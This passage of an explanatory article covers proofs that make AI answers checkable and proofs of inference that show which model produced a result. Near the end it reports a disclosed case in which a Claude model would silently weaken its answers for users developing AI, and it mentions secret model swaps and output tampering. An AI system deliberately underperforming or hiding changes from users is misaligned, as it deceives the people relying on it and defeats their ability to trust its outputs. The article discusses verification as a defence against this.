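Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide the left side, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. This verifier never accepts a wrong answer. If the model answered 3, for example, it could not find such a pair of numbers, because every sum of multiples of 84 and 30 is a multiple of 6.

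Amit and colleagues trained a small language model, with 6.3 million parameters, in four ways:

| What the model learned from | Right answers | Answers proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | None |
| Answers and proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Answers and proofs, then rewards for each accepted proof | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers, proofs and the intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The model that also learned the intermediate steps proved 96 answers in 100, and the user can be certain of those. About 2.6 of the other four were right, so an unproved answer still had roughly a two-in-three chance of being right. With a proof of inference for the model trained on answers alone, the user could have been 99.8% sure of each answer but not certain of any.

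As with a certificate of optimality, it doesn't matter who found the answer, so a provider could switch models or correct mistakes without losing the guarantee.

Someone has to define a right answer precisely enough for a program to check it. A program can check that tent B has the highest score, but not that you will be glad you bought it. Amit and colleagues also had to train a separate model for each kind of question, and they list a single model that could satisfy many verifiers as future work.

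For questions without such a program, researchers have tried using language models or people as verifiers. *Trust but Verify* (2026) has one language model question another about its answers to open-ended expert questions, and acknowledges that the formal guarantees of interactive proofs no longer apply. Researchers then have to measure, on real questions, whether the verifier's approval is evidence of a good answer. Much research assumes that whoever checks an answer does so correctly, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes, but a person checking a long argument about tents might make mistakes.

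### Does a proof make a result "correct"?

Some companies promise more than proof that a result came from a stated model. On its website, Inference Labs offers cryptographic guarantees that "every AI result is correct, untampered, and privacy-preserving." The page still has placeholder text and may be a draft.

In cryptography, a result is correct if it matches the output of the agreed computation, so a proof that the model chose B proves that B is correct in this sense. Anchuri and colleagues likewise write that cryptographic proof systems provide "strong correctness guarantees". But Inference Labs also suggests on its page using its proofs for healthcare and credit scoring, where most readers would take "correct" to mean the right diagnosis or a fair credit score.

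The promise may be too broad even in the cryptographic sense. The page describes dividing a model into slices and proving only the critical ones, while the others run at normal speed. An error in an unproven slice could change the result.

Proving where a recommendation came from is still useful. If tent B collapses in the snow, the provider might blame someone else for the recommendation. Anthropic gives two realistic possibilities: a routing service that secretly switched to another model to save money, and an attacker who altered the text on its way to the user. A valid proof rules out both, so investigators can focus on the model and its inputs. It also protects an honest provider from blame for a recommendation its model never made. According to the announcement for the *AViD Workshop 2026*, AI developers also want such proofs to guard against employees or outsiders tampering with a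 deployed model.

A proof of inference also lets the customer check that their answer came from the model that received the test score. Zhang and colleagues designed FairZK to do the same for a fairness result. The provider proves once that the committed model is fair, and each customer can then check that the same model made their decision.

Provenance can also expose changes a provider makes for only some users. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* describes a case from June 2026. Anthropic disclosed in the documentation for its newly released Claude Fable model that it would silently weaken the model's answers if a classifier detected someone using it to develop advanced language models. It might do this by changing the prompt, steering the model's internal values or making small changes to its weights. After a public outcry, Anthropic began sending those requests to another model,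 Opus 4.8, and telling the user. Forethought warns that a company could make similar changes without disclosing them, aimed at one political party or even one person.

A proof tied to Fable's original weights and computation would fail if Anthropic had changed the weights or steered the internal values. A changed prompt would make it fail only if the claim specified the prompt. But if a provider committed to the whole system, including the classifier and the instructions for weakening answers, every weakened answer would have a valid proof. Users would need an auditor to examine the committed system to find out whether it weakens answers. Forethought suggests that companies publish a "system spec" describing how the whole service behaves, which the auditor could compare with the committed system.
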